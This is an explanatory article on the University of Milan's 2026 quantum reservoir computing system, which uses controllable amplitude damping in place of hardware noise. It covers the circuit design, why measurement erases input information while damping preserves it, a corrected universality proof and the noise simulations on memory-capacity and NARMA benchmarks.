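# The University of Milan's brain-inspired AI for quantum computers and its use of quantum noise

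## What the Milan team announced, and how a quantum reservoir works

On 4 May 2026 the University of Milan announced an artificial intelligence system for quantum computers that handles sequential data using a process engineers usually treat as noise. A team led by Enrico Prati, who teaches theoretical physics of matter at the university, built the system. The press release, Università degli Studi di Milano's *Computer quantistici* (2026), compares it to the way neurons work in the brain. The system uses quantum reservoir computing, in which an untrained quantum circuit transforms the incoming data and an ordinary computer then learns to read the result.

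*Quantum reservoir computing induced by controllable damping* (Ricci, Monzani and colleagues, 2026), the article behind the announcement, appeared in the journal *npj Quantum Information*. The university's repository dates it 17 April 2026, a little over two weeks before the publicity. Emanuele Ricci, Francesco Monzani, Luca Nigro and Prati wrote the article and had posted a preprint under the same title in August 2025 (Ricci, Monzani and colleagues, 2025). This account follows the preprint, which may differ from the journal version.

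Two studies underlie the announcement, and they get their noise from different sources. The earlier one, *Non-unital noise in a superconducting quantum computer as a computational resource* (Monzani, Ricci and colleagues, 2024), used intrinsic noise, which the hardware produces by itself. The team ran a circuit of seven qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) on an IBM machine and showed that one component of the machine's noise, amplitude damping, was useful. Amplitude damping is a loss of energy that moves a qubit from state 1 towards state 0. In the study that the university announced in May 2026, the team instead adds gates that produce damping at a strength it can set.

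Ricci and colleagues accordingly call their method "noise-independent" and recommend it for future fault-tolerant machines, which correct their own errors. The term refers to the source of the damping and does not mean that the circuit is immune to noise, since the team blames other kinds of hardware noise for the weaker results on its harder tests. The press release is less precise. In it, the university defines noise as any uncontrolled interaction between the qubits and their surroundings, which excludes damping that the team switches on with a gate. The claim that the system exploits background noise fits the 2024 study well but the newly published one only loosely.

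The change of approach had a practical reason. Monzani and colleagues called their results on the IBM machine relatively poor and gave an explanation unusual in quantum computing, that the hardware's error rates had already fallen too low for this kind of network to function. They concluded that the field needed new algorithms to increase the damping of qubits, and the controllable-damping study provides one.

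According to the press release, the group noticed in 2015 that a family of artificial intelligence algorithms might benefit from the noise of quantum computers, but no hardware existed then to demonstrate it. Funding came at the end of 2023 from the PNRR, Italy's national recovery plan, and the two results followed after about two years of work. One of the projects that funded both studies is subtitled "Noise as a resource in low power physical computing". The partner university's project page, Politecnico di Milano's *PhysiComp*, describes a plan to build noise-assisted reservoir computers on quantum computers and on chips with artificial neurons that signal in pulses. Prati works on both kinds of hardware, and Prati (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists quantum machine learning and silicon neuromorphic (brain-like) systems as separate lines of research.

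The 2015 date comes from the team's recollection. The related publications begin in 2017, when Prati reviewed in general terms the combination of deep learning and quantum hardware. In 2023 Prati, Riccardo Molteni and Claudio Destri published a study of a quantum echo state network, the type of reservoir computer that the announced system also uses. That network discarded old inputs by deliberately resetting its qubits, without using damping.

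### Reservoir computing, step by step

Sequential data are hard for machine learning because the right output usually depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one. As Tariq, Talha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantum Reservoir Computing*, a survey of the field, a plain feedforward network carries nothing over from one input to the next, so each input has to include the relevant history. A recurrent network carries an internal state forward, but it is hard to train. The correction that training sends back through the time steps changes in size at every step, and over a long sequence it can shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

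Reservoir computing uses a dynamical system with an internal state but does not train that system. The system, called the reservoir, can be a simulated network, an optical device or a set of qubits. At each time step t, it receives one value x_t of the input sequence, and a fixed rule determines its new state from that value and its previous state. The operator records a few signals from the reservoir at every step, written together as z_t. Training adjusts only the readout, a linear layer that multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the products to give the output y_t.

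For this to work, the reservoir's state must depend on the data and not on the state it started in. A reservoir computer with this property is an echo state network, a design that Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2001. In the formal test, two copies of the same reservoir start in different states and receive the same inputs, and the difference between their states must shrink towards zero. A related property is fading memory, which means that older inputs influence the present output less and less. Changing a value in the distant past should barely affect the output, even if the same change to a recent value could affect it a good deal.

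A toy reservoir whose state is a single number s shows both properties. Its rule is s_t = ½ s_{t−1} + x_t. If two copies receive the same inputs but start at 0 and 8, the gap between them halves at every step and is below 0.01 after ten. An input from ten steps ago counts for about a thousandth of its original value. With 0.99 in place of ½, the starting gap takes almost 700 steps to shrink a thousandfold. With 0.01, the reservoir holds almost nothing but the current input. The right rate of loss depends on the task. Tariq and colleagues describe the same trade-off in quantum reservoirs, where loss that is too fast removes useful recent inputs and loss that is too slow leaves traces of the starting state.

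The toy model is too simple to be very useful because its state is only a weighted sum of past inputs. Many tasks require a nonlinear function of the inputs, such as the product of the current input and the one from five steps earlier. A linear readout can't compute that product from the separate inputs, whatever its weights, so the reservoir has to combine them nonlinearly. A good reservoir produces many signals, each a different nonlinear function of recent inputs, and training only has to find the readout weights that fit the task.

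The starting state still affects the early signals, so the operator discards the first part of the record, called the washout period. Monzani and colleagues discarded ten steps in their simulations, and Ricci and colleagues discarded twenty from input sequences of 200 values. The signals from the training period that follows go into a table H, with one row for each time step and one column for each signal. The list ŷ contains the outputs that the network should have given. Linear regression then finds the weights w that minimize the sum of the squared differences between Hw and ŷ. The formula is w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀŷ, which a laptop can evaluate in an instant. The weights then stay fixed, and the network has to predict outputs for a part of the sequence that wasn't used in the fit.

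The number of signals must stay well below the number of training steps, or the regression will fit chance patterns in the training data. When the Milan team used about 130 signals with 130 training steps, recall of past inputs fell almost to zero on new data. The main experiments use at most 63 signals.

Nothing in the reservoir depends on the task, so one recording can serve several tasks. To recover the input from three steps ago and also compute a nonlinear function of the last five inputs, a user runs the quantum circuit once on the input sequence and then does two regressions.

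### Why the circuit stays untrained

Machine learning on present-day quantum computers usually uses a variational circuit, in which the gate settings are the parameters to learn. A classical computer chooses the settings, the quantum computer runs the circuit many times to estimate the error, and the classical computer then adjusts the settings. Each adjustment requires another round of runs on the quantum computer.

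Worse, training can reach a barren plateau, a region where the error hardly changes whichever way the settings move. For many types of circuit, these regions spread as the number of qubits grows. The slope that training has to follow then becomes smaller than the statistical scatter of the measurements, so training for longer does not help much.

Training only the readout avoids both difficulties, because the regression runs after the quantum computer has produced its record, uses no quantum hardware and involves no search through a flat landscape. Tariq and colleagues caution that somebody still has to calibrate the device, choose the reservoir's design and take enough measurements. In the Milan system, one such design choice is the strength of the damping. Ricci and colleagues know of no general way to work out the best value in advance, so they find it by trial on a simulator. This is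 a modest form of tuning, since it sets one number instead of all the parameters of a circuit.

### Qubits, gates and measurements

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state can be 0, 1 or a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring a qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² or 1 with probability |β|², but never reveals α and β themselves. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state matching the result, a change physicists call collapse.

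Gates change a qubit's state between measurements. A rotation gate turns the state through a chosen angle, and the Milan circuit uses such rotations to encode its input numbers. If a qubit starts in state 0, rotating it about the X axis by an angle x gives a probability of sin²(x/2) of measuring 1. That probability is 25% at 60 degrees and 100% at 180 degrees. The response is therefore already nonlinear in x, although the laws of quantum evolution are linear.

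Another gate, the controlled NOT (CNOT), acts on two qubits. It flips the target qubit only if the control qubit is in state 1. When the control is in a combination of 0 and 1, the gate can entangle the pair, so that neither qubit has a definite state of its own and their outcomes become linked. Ricci and colleagues use a small example to show why this matters for the readout. In one state of two qubits, each outcome is a separate coin toss. In another, which is entangled, each outcome taken alone is still a coin toss, but the two always agree. The single-qubit averages are the same for both states, but the average of the product of the two outcomes is 0 for independent tosses and 1 for tosses that always agree.

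A single measurement gives only a random bit, so the operator repeats the whole circuit many times, and each repetition is called a shot. For each qubit, the team records the average of an observable called Z, which counts outcome 0 as +1 and outcome 1 as −1. With S shots, this average is the number of zeros minus the number of ones, divided by S, and it can fall anywhere between −1 and +1. If the true value is z, sampling error gives the estimate a variance of (1 − z²)/S. The simulations in the controllable-damping study use 50,000 shots, so the typical error is at most about 0.0045. Halving that error would take four times as many shots.

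Physicists describe the average over many runs with the density matrix, written ρ. For one qubit, it is a two-by-two table. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1. The off-diagonal entries, called coherences, show whether the qubit is in a true combination of the two states or only in one of them at random. If half of the runs leave a qubit in 0 and half leave it in 1, the diagonal entries are both ½ and the coherences are zero. An equal combination of 0 and 1 has the same diagonal, but its coherences are not zero. A suitable rotation before the measurement distinguishes the two, because it can turn the combination into a state that gives 0 every time, whereas the random mixture gives 0 in half of the runs after any rotation.

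That half-and-half mixture is the maximally mixed state of one qubit. Every measurement outcome is equally likely in this state, so it retains no information about the input. Measuring N qubits gives one of 2^N possible strings of outcomes, each with probability 1/2^N in the maximally mixed state.

The Bloch sphere represents the density matrix of one qubit as a point on or inside a ball of radius 1. State 0 is at the north pole and state 1 is at the south pole. Other points on the surface are definite combinations of the two, points inside are mixtures, and the maximally mixed state is at the centre. A point's height above or below the equator is the Z average. A rotation gate moves the point around the ball without changing its distance from the centre. A measurement, averaged over its outcomes, moves the point horizontally onto the axis between the poles. This preserves only the point's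 height, so any point that was off the axis ends up closer to the centre.

No such picture exists for a register of several qubits, and the amount of information in ρ grows very quickly with the number of qubits. Monzani and colleagues count 4^N − 1 independent components for N qubits, or 16,383 for their seven, and treat them as the hidden nodes of the network. The readout in their study uses at most seven of these, the Z averages of the individual qubits. People often cite such figures to promote quantum reservoirs, but Tariq and colleagues warn against taking them at face value, because a component contributes to a prediction only if the encoding, the dynamics and the measurements expose it.

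### One time step of the Milan circuit

The circuit repeats one block of operations for every value in the input sequence. The block first encodes the current value x as an angle and rotates every qubit by that angle about the X axis. CNOT gates then link each qubit to its neighbour along a chain, so that one qubit's state influences the others. Ricci and colleagues also try a version with Toffoli gates, in which the states of two control qubits determine whether a third qubit flips. The intrinsic-noise study uses much the same layout but rotates the qubits about two axes, which are X and Z in its diagram but X and Y in its description of the circuit.

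The hardware then measures every qubit while the circuit is still running, an operation known as mid-circuit measurement. In a seven-qubit reservoir, one shot might give the string 0110100. The control software stores the string, and the qubits stay in the state they collapsed to. The qubits are not reset to zero, so the rotations for the next input act on 0110100.

The reservoir retains information about earlier inputs because the probabilities of the next string depend on both the new input and the current string, whose own probabilities depended on the previous input. Within a single run, after a complete measurement, only the seven bits of the measured string carry that information forward. The finer dependence on the past appears only across thousands of runs, in how often each string occurs at each step.

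A single run and the average over runs need different formulas. *General theory of monitored Quantum Reservoir Computing* (Morguí-Sancho, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) calls the random path of one run a quantum trajectory and describes the average by adding up the results of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If ρ̃ is the density matrix after the encoding and Π_m is the projector that keeps only outcome string m, the averaged state after the measurement is ρ = Σ_m Π_m ρ̃ Π_m. The sum removes the coherences and leaves the diagonal, a list of 128 probabilities for seven qubits. The Milan preprint writes a single projector in place of this sum, which taken literally describes one run, but the accompanying text makes clear that the team means the average over runs. The Z averages for the readout come from this averaged state.

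Other quantum reservoirs on gate-based machines handle past inputs differently. The 2023 network of Molteni, Destri and Prati belongs to a type in which the input sets the probability of applying one fixed circuit or another, and resets at random times remove old information. Some designs divide the qubits into two groups. One group takes in the data, interacts with a hidden group that stores the history, and is then measured and reset. The Milan circuit has no hidden group, so every reservoir qubit takes in data and can be measured.

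The Milan circuit keeps running after each measurement, which saves a great deal of work. Many earlier proposals either ignored the disturbance that measurement causes or avoided it by reinitialising the reservoir after each measurement and replaying the inputs up to the next point of interest. For a sequence of 200 values, replaying everything from the beginning takes 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 blocks to complete one shot at every time step, while the Milan circuit takes 200. Morguí-Sancho and colleagues also object that restarting rules out real-time processing. The Milan circuit avoids restarting within a shot, but its signals are averages over many shots, each of which runs through the whole input sequence. A single device therefore completes the averages only after the data have gone through it thousands of times, and processing a live stream would need many copies of the reservoir running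 side by side.

The controllable-damping study adds a controlled rotation between the measurement and the next input. This rotation uses a helper qubit to push each qubit partway back towards 0. The block then repeats with the next value of the sequence.

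## The mathematical case: why measurement erases the input and damping preserves it

The Milan circuit pushes its qubits back towards 0 because repeated measurement would otherwise make it unresponsive to its data. Monzani and colleagues explain why in the intrinsic-noise study, and Ricci and colleagues rely on the same argument in the controllable-damping study. The argument concerns how well any measurement could distinguish the states that two different inputs produce.

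### Distance from the maximally mixed state

The usual measure of the difference between two density matrices ρ and σ is the trace distance, T(ρ, σ) = ½‖ρ − σ‖₁, where ‖ρ − σ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of ρ − σ. The distance is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that some measurement can always tell apart. If a qubit is equally likely to be in either of two states, the best possible measurement identifies the right one with probability ½(1 + T), according to the Holevo–Helstrom theorem. For one qubit, T is half the straight-line distance between the points that represent the two states in the Bloch sphere.

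Suppose that the register is in state ρ and that the next input is either x or y. The encoding gates turn ρ into ρ_x = U_x ρ U_x† in the first case and into ρ_y = U_y ρ U_y† in the second. U_x is the matrix of the gates for input x, and U_x† is its inverse. Monzani and colleagues bound the distance between the two results:

T(ρ_x, ρ_y) ≤ C(U) · C(|x − y|) · T(ρ, I/d)

Here I/d is the maximally mixed state, with d = 2^N for N qubits. The two constants depend on the gates and on the gap between the inputs. The bound follows from writing ρ as I/d + δ. The gates leave I/d unchanged whatever the input, so any difference between ρ_x and ρ_y comes from δ. If δ is small, the difference is small too, however far apart the inputs are. Simulations by Monzani and colleagues, averaged over 100 starting states or 100 input values, also show that two inputs produce more widely separated states when the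 register is further from the maximally mixed state.

The bound is only an upper limit, so distance from the maximally mixed state is necessary for telling inputs apart but not sufficient. For example, a qubit at the point where the X axis meets the surface of the Bloch sphere is as far from that state as a qubit can be, yet a rotation about X does not move it.

In one round of the circuit, rotations and CNOT gates preserve this distance exactly. A measurement, averaged over its outcomes, can only preserve or reduce it, because it removes the coherences. Measurement doesn't change states without coherences, including random mixtures of bit strings, so the distance between them stays the same. Monzani and colleagues state that the distance survives only if every qubit is already in a definite 0 or 1, which is too strict. The loss happens because each new rotation creates coherences that the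 next measurement removes.

This holds only for the average over outcomes, so the single projector in the Milan formulas would not give the inequality. The string that one run produces is as far from the maximally mixed state as a state can get. But the statistics over many runs gradually stop depending on the data, and after enough steps every string turns up equally often whatever the inputs were.

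A distance that never grows need not shrink to zero, but Morguí-Sancho and colleagues show when it does for one qubit. A single round of rotation and measurement preserves the distance between two states only if the rotation turns their difference onto the axis between the poles. After that round, every remaining difference lies along the axis. The next rotation tilts it away, and the next measurement shortens it. Two rounds therefore shrink every distance, unless the rotation maps the axis onto itself, as a turn of 0 or 180 degrees does. For any other rotation, repeated rounds bring the qubit to the maximally mixed state from any starting point.

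### One qubit, step by step

The whole mechanism fits into one line of algebra for a single qubit. Let z be the qubit's Z average, which is also its height in the Bloch sphere. After a measurement the qubit lies on the axis between the poles. Rotating it about X by the input angle x reduces its height from z to z cos x, and the measurement removes the sideways part. Damping at rate γ moves a fraction γ of the probability of 1 over to 0, which changes a height h into (1 − γ)h + γ. One full step is therefore

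z′ = (1 − γ) z cos x + γ

This follows the order in the intrinsic-noise simulations, where damping acts just before the measurement. The controllable-damping circuit instead measures first and damps afterwards, so the same equation describes the height after damping, and the measured value is z cos x.

A qubit that starts in state 0 has z = 1. If it receives the same input at every step, with cos x = 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees), and there is no damping, each step multiplies z by 0.9. After 40 steps, z is about 0.015 and the probability of measuring 0 is 50.7%, nearly the same as a coin toss. With the 50,000 shots used in the controllable-damping simulations, z would fall below the typical sampling error after about 52 steps, or about 25 if cos x were 0.8. A 90-degree rotation has cos x = 0, so it erases everything in one step.

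With γ = 0.15, z instead settles near 0.64 when cos x is 0.9 and near 0.47 when cos x is 0.8. The two inputs now produce different values of z that last as long as the inputs do. The table shows how this depends on the damping strength. Its last column gives the fraction of an initial difference between two copies of the qubit that remains after ten steps with cos x = 0.9.

| Damping γ | Settled z, cos x = 0.9 | Settled z, cos x = 0.8 | Gap | Difference left after ten steps |
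|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 28% |
| 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without damping, the measurement result tends towards 50/50 whatever the input. Complete damping puts the qubit in state 0 at every step, so the output doesn't depend on the input either. Between these extremes, the damping also determines how quickly the influence of the past fades. At γ = 0.15 and cos x = 0.9, the difference between two starting states shrinks by a factor of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 per step, or 0.765^k after k steps. About 7% of it is left after ten steps and 0.5% after twenty, so the qubit has the echo state property and fading memory.

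For inputs that change over time, write a_t for (1 − γ) cos x_t. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

z_t = γ (1 + a_t + a_t a_{t−1} + a_t a_{t−1} a_{t−2} + …)

Each term is the contribution of one past damping step, which adds an amount γ that later inputs then multiply. If γ is zero, the damping steps add nothing and only the shrinking starting state remains. Some of the nonlinearity comes from the products in these terms. For example, the third term contains the cosine of the current input times the cosine of the previous one.

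The example leaves out entanglement. In the real circuit, CNOT gates make each qubit's outcome depend on its neighbours, so a rate such as 0.9 per step does not apply to seven qubits, but measurement still erases the input. In a fully measured circuit without damping, each step multiplies the list of 2^N outcome probabilities by a table of numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Such a table leaves equal probabilities unchanged, so once the register reaches the maximally mixed state, no input can move it. In a simulation of 40 steps with random inputs, averaged over ten repetitions, Monzani and colleagues found that amplitude damping kept the register away from that state.

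### The theorem on unital reservoirs

The example follows from a general theorem. A channel is any physically possible rule that turns one density matrix into another. The input value determines which channel a reservoir applies. A channel is unital if it leaves the maximally mixed state unchanged, and non-unital otherwise. All gates are unital, and so is a measurement averaged over its outcomes. Amplitude damping is non-unital because it turns an equal mixture of 0 and 1 into one with more 0 than 1. A channel is strictly contractive if it multiplies the distance between any two states by no more than some fixed factor below 1.

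Martínez-Peña and Ortega (2022), in *Quantum reservoir computing in finite dimensions*, proved that a strictly contractive reservoir ends in the maximally mixed state for every input sequence exactly when its channel is unital for every input. The proof describes the state by a vector v of averages, which generalises the Bloch sphere to any number of qubits and is zero for the maximally mixed state. Every channel then takes the form

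v_t = p(x_t) v_{t−1} + q(x_t)

where p is a matrix and q a vector, and both may depend on the input. For the single qubit above, p is (1 − γ) cos x and q is γ. A unital channel has q = 0, since it must map the zero vector to itself. Contraction then shrinks v to nothing, and the output is constant. Conversely, if the state stays maximally mixed whatever the inputs, the update rule itself must leave that state unchanged, so the channel is unital.

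The output still becomes constant if the data is encoded in the noise. Martínez-Peña and Ortega give the example of depolarizing noise, which has some probability of replacing the state with the maximally mixed one, and let the input control that probability. But the theorem assumes that the input sequence extends indefinitely into the past. A unital reservoir can respond to data for a while, so an undamped circuit may handle a short sequence well enough.

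Monzani and colleagues restate the theorem without the condition that the contraction apply to differences between states. Their version requires the channel to shrink everything it acts on, which is impossible because every channel has at least one fixed point, a state it leaves unchanged. They also count phase damping, which removes coherences without losing energy, as strictly contractive. Morguí-Sancho and colleagues point out that phase damping alone is not strictly contractive, although repeated rounds of rotation and phase damping do contract. Neither slip affects the conclusion about unital noise.

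A more serious limitation is that non-unital noise does not guarantee a useful reservoir. Martínez-Peña and Ortega generalised their theorem in the same paper to show that a strictly contractive reservoir gives a constant output exactly when its fixed point is the same for every input, wherever that point lies. Complete damping is one such case. Another would arise if the Milan circuit encoded its data only in rotations about the Z axis. Damping would bring each qubit to state 0, which lies on that axis, and the rotations would leave it there.

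Martínez-Peña and Ortega's follow-up, *Input-dependence in quantum reservoir computing* (2024), constructs a less obvious failure by combining amplitude damping with a fixed rotation of matching strength. The state always returns to the axis about which the input rotates it, so the output is constant even though the channel is non-unital. The Milan circuit avoids this problem because it damps towards the pole and rotates about X. Its settled value changes with the input, as the one-qubit equation shows.

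Unital noise can also have an effect once damping is present. *Harnessing Dephasing for Quantum Reservoir Computing with a Minimum Complexity Architecture* (2026) shows that adding pure dephasing, a loss of coherence, changes the states that a reservoir with amplitude damping settles into. But in the one-qubit example, dephasing just before the measurement would have no effect, because the measurement removes the coherences anyway.

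### The proof of universality

Monzani and colleagues go further and argue that their type of network is universal, meaning that for any target function with fading memory and any required accuracy, some network of this type approximates the function to that accuracy. The proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, best known for showing that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. Here the functions take whole input sequences instead of numbers, and reservoir outputs replace the polynomials.

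The theorem requires a suitable space of inputs, which the authors secure by restricting every value to between 0 and 1 and giving less weight to differences in the distant past. The family of reservoirs must then meet three conditions:

- Every reservoir in the family has fading memory.
- For any two different input sequences, at least one reservoir in the family gives different outputs.
- The outputs form a polynomial algebra, so that sums and products of outputs from the family also belong to it.

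The third condition is the easiest. If two reservoirs run side by side on the same data and an ordinary computer adds or multiplies their outputs, the combined device counts as a larger member of the family.

The proof of fading memory requires amplitude damping to be strictly contractive. The calculation splits the channel into two parts, finds the factors 1 − γ/2 and γ/2, and keeps the larger one. But the contributions of the two parts add up, so the factors must be added too, which gives 1 and does not establish contraction. The claim is still correct. In the Bloch sphere, damping multiplies horizontal differences by √(1 − γ) and vertical ones by 1 − γ, so every distance shrinks to at most √(1 − γ) times its original value, or 0.92 times for γ = 0.15. With several damped qubits, any state has some chance of decaying to all zeros, so two damped states always overlap and can't remain perfectly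 distinguishable, which is enough for strict contraction. Gates and measurements can't undo this contraction because they never increase the distance between states.

The second condition, separation, causes more trouble. Monzani and colleagues derive it from the claim that a damped reservoir has a unique fixed point for each input, different for different inputs. Their Lemma 2 considers one step without measurement, in which the gates U act on the state and the damping channel E follows. State 0 is the only fixed point of the damping. From this, the lemma concludes that the fixed point of the whole step is

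ρ* = U†|0⟩⟨0|U

Substituting ρ* into the step shows that this is wrong. The gates turn ρ* into UU†|0⟩⟨0|UU†, which is |0⟩⟨0| because U and U† cancel. Damping leaves state 0 unchanged, so the step maps ρ* to state 0 instead of back to ρ*. These two states are the same only when the gates leave state 0 unchanged, in which case the input has no effect on it. With cos x = 0.9, for example, the printed fixed point has height 0.9 in the Bloch sphere, and a single step takes it to height 1.

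An input-dependent fixed point does exist, though. Setting z′ = z in the one-qubit equation gives

z* = γ / (1 − (1 − γ) cos x)

For γ = 0.15 and cos x = 0.9 this is 0.638, and substituting it back gives 0.765 × 0.638 + 0.15 = 0.638. The value falls steadily as x grows from 0 to π radians, so every input between 0 and 1 radian has a different fixed point. If negative inputs were allowed, x and −x would share a fixed point because they have the same cosine. Without the measurement, as in the lemma, the fixed point also depends on the input. It lies at a height of about 0.14 for cos x = 0.9 and 0.11 for cos x = 0.8, well inside the sphere. In their 2024 paper, Martínez-Peña and Ortega likewise derive an input-dependent fixed point for a qubit that rotates and decays at the same time.

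Correcting the lemma does not quite complete the proof. To show that two sequences lead to different outputs, Monzani and colleagues start the circuit in the fixed point of one of the inputs. But the state of a long-running reservoir depends on its earlier inputs, so nobody can choose that starting point. A single reservoir may also give the same output for two different input histories if a change in one input compensates for a change in another.

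The sum for z_t gives a way around this problem. It is a power series in 1 − γ, multiplied by γ, and the coefficient of (1 − γ)^j is the product of the cosines of the last j inputs. These cosines are never zero for inputs between 0 and 1, so if two sequences differ anywhere, some coefficient differs. Two different power series can agree only at isolated values of γ. Almost any strength of damping therefore separates a given pair of sequences, and a family that includes a range of strengths separates all pairs. Such a family is universal, and a circuit with adjustable damping provides one.

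Here, "universal" means only that a good enough network exists somewhere in an unlimited family. The result does not specify how many qubits or parallel copies that network needs. Nor does it give an accuracy for a fixed circuit of seven qubits, whose memory is limited in any case by the number of its signals. It also assumes exact averages, while real ones have sampling error. The repaired argument uses only single qubits side by side, with no entanglement between them, so universality is not evidence of a quantum advantage.

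Separation also doesn't guarantee memory. Martínez-Peña and Ortega describe a reservoir that has no memory, because its state depends only on the present input, yet its outputs over time distinguish every pair of different input sequences.

### When the measurement supplies the damping

In the Milan account, measurement destroys information and damping repairs the loss. Morguí-Sancho and colleagues show in their general theory of monitored reservoirs, published in July 2026, that these roles depend on the kind of measurement. They model measurement as indirect, meaning that a reservoir qubit interacts with a second qubit, the probe, and the hardware measures the probe. The interaction determines how much the outcome reveals about the reservoir qubit and what happens to that qubit.

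One choice of gates produces dephasing on average. At full strength, dephasing is the ordinary projective measurement that the Milan circuit uses, which leaves each qubit in a definite 0 or 1. Dephasing is unital at any strength, so in a circuit that otherwise consists only of gates, a weaker measurement delays the drift to the maximally mixed state but doesn't prevent it. The theory confirms the Milan argument on this point.

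Another choice produces amplitude damping. If the reservoir qubit is in state 1, a controlled rotation turns the probe through an angle θ. A CNOT gate then flips the reservoir qubit if the probe is in state 1. An outcome of 1 means that the reservoir qubit was in state 1 and is now in state 0. Averaged over outcomes, this is damping at the rate γ = sin²(θ/2). The measurement that reads the data also moves the reservoir qubit towards state 0, so the circuit needs no other source of dissipation.

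Morguí-Sancho and colleagues simulated five interacting qubits to illustrate the difference. They ran the simulation from five starting states with the same inputs, then from one starting state with two different input sequences. Without any measurement, the system's state always depended on its starting state. Projective or dephasing measurements removed that dependence, but they also erased the effect of the inputs. Amplitude-damping measurements removed the dependence on the starting state while keeping the two input sequences distinguishable. Measuring three of the five qubits and resetting them had the same effect, but measuring those three without a reset did not.

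Every gate-based echo state network that relies on mid-circuit measurement needs some non-unital step, which damping, a reset or a suitable measurement can provide. Monzani and colleagues call damping essential for these networks, which is too broad if it means damping as a separate ingredient. The claim does hold for the circuit they built, where projective measurements cover the register and everything else, apart from the damping, is unital. Morguí-Sancho and colleagues accordingly list both Milan studies under reservoirs with non-unital noise.

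Using a weak measurement to provide the damping requires more shots, because each shot gives less information. Morguí-Sancho and colleagues derive a formula by which estimating a z near 0 with γ = 0.15 takes about twelve times as many shots as a projective measurement. The strength of the measurement also affects which inputs the reservoir recalls. At θ = 180 degrees the reservoir retains only the current input, and weaker measurements improve recall of older inputs but worsen recall of recent ones.

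They also compared measurements in a reservoir that already had dissipation, because the circuit reset and rewrote one qubit for each input. Projective measurements gave the best recall of inputs from one or two steps back, better even than an idealised readout that did not disturb the system. Weak dephasing measurements did better over longer delays, but needed about 100,000 shots to do so for an input from four steps back. They needed about 10 million to do better on total memory. The Milan simulations used 50,000 shots, fewer than either figure. If these results carry over to the Milan reservoir, the team's combination of projective measurement and separate damping is a reasonable choice at that number of shots.

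The theory also suggests that the Milan design could measure its ancillas, the helper qubits that absorb what the reservoir loses, and use the outcomes as extra signals for the readout. The controllable-damping circuit already resets the ancillas, and measuring a qubit immediately before resetting it does not change the averaged behaviour of the rest of the circuit.

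## Simulations: which kinds of noise help

The theorem on unital channels applies to circuits that run indefinitely. It doesn't show how well a seven-qubit circuit performs on 200 inputs, so Monzani and colleagues simulated that case with one kind of noise at a time. They tested the circuit on two benchmarks, recalling past inputs and computing a nonlinear function of recent ones.

### How the benchmarks work

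Memory capacity measures how well the trained readout can reproduce the input from k steps ago. The target is ŷ_t = x_{t−k}, and the score for that delay is

MC_k = Cov²(y, ŷ) / (Var(y) · Var(ŷ))

This is the squared correlation between the output y and the target ŷ. It is 1 if the output rises and falls exactly in proportion to the target, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. The overall memory capacity averages the scores for delays from 1 to K:

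MC = (MC_1 + MC_2 + … + MC_K) / K

Monzani and colleagues set K to 10, so a circuit that recalled the last three inputs perfectly and nothing older would score 0.3. Ricci and colleagues instead add up the scores for delays from 0 to 20 and divide by 20, which would give the same circuit a score of 0.2.

NARMA-p, short for nonlinear autoregressive moving average, tests memory and nonlinearity together. A formula generates the target sequence from the inputs, and the reservoir has to reproduce it from those inputs alone. In the usual form,

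ŷ_t = a ŷ_{t−1} + b ŷ_{t−1} (ŷ_{t−1} + … + ŷ_{t−p}) + c x_{t−p} x_{t−1} + d

Each target value depends on the previous target value, on that value multiplied by the sum of the last p target values, and on the product of a recent input and the input p − 1 steps before it. A larger p requires a longer memory. Monzani and colleagues set a, b, c and d to 0.4, 0.1, 1 and 0.1, while Ricci and colleagues use the more common 0.3, 0.05, 1.5 and 0.1. Both studies take the two inputs one step later than in the usual form.

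The formula printed in both preprints lacks the factor ŷ_{t−1} in front of the sum. With the constants of the intrinsic-noise study, a NARMA-8 target computed that way would grow without limit, because the weights on the target values add up to 0.4 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.2. The team reports results for NARMA-8, so it presumably calculated them with the usual form.

The normalised mean square error (NMSE) compares the output with the target over the test period. Monzani and colleagues define it as

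NMSE = Σ (ŷ_t − y_t)² / Σ ŷ_t²

A perfect output scores 0, and an output stuck at zero scores 1. But with this version, a constant guess can also score close to 0 when the target hardly varies. The input in both Milan studies is a product of three sine waves that stays between −0.1 and 0.1, which keeps the NARMA-2 target between about 0.177 and 0.196. A constant guess in the middle of that range would score below 0.004. Ricci and colleagues instead divide by Σ (ŷ_t − μ)², where μ is the mean of the target, so always guessing μ scores 1. Because the divisors and the constants differ, the errors in the two studies can't be compared directly.

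### One kind of noise at a time

The simulated circuit had seven qubits and ran for 200 time steps, with 10 for washout, 130 for training and 60 for testing. Monzani and colleagues took 100,000 shots per run and tried 100 noise strengths. They applied amplitude damping, phase damping and depolarizing noise in separate runs. The table shows how each type of noise affects a single qubit in the Bloch sphere, using the standard definitions.

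| Noise of strength γ | Distance from the vertical axis | Height z | Maximally mixed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude damping | multiplied by √(1 − γ) | becomes (1 − γ)z + γ | moves towards state 0 |
| Phase damping | multiplied by 1 − γ | unchanged | stays where it is |
| Depolarizing noise | multiplied by 1 − 4γ/3 | multiplied by 1 − 4γ/3 | stays where it is |

Only amplitude damping raised the memory capacity and lowered the error on the NARMA tasks. Monzani and colleagues report that the other two kinds of noise made both scores worse. The best strength was near γ = 0.03, at which a qubit in state 1 has a 3% chance of dropping to state 0 at each step. The exact optimum is uncertain. The preprint also gives a general value of about 0.02, and the best values for individual tasks were 0.024 for NARMA-2, 0.03 for NARMA-5 and 0.014 for NARMA-8. The team smoothed its curves over ten neighbouring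 strengths, so small differences between these values probably mean little.

Such weak damping suits the tasks. In the one-qubit equation, damping at γ = 0.03 removes only about 22% of a difference in height over eight steps, so traces of the oldest input that NARMA-8 needs can survive.

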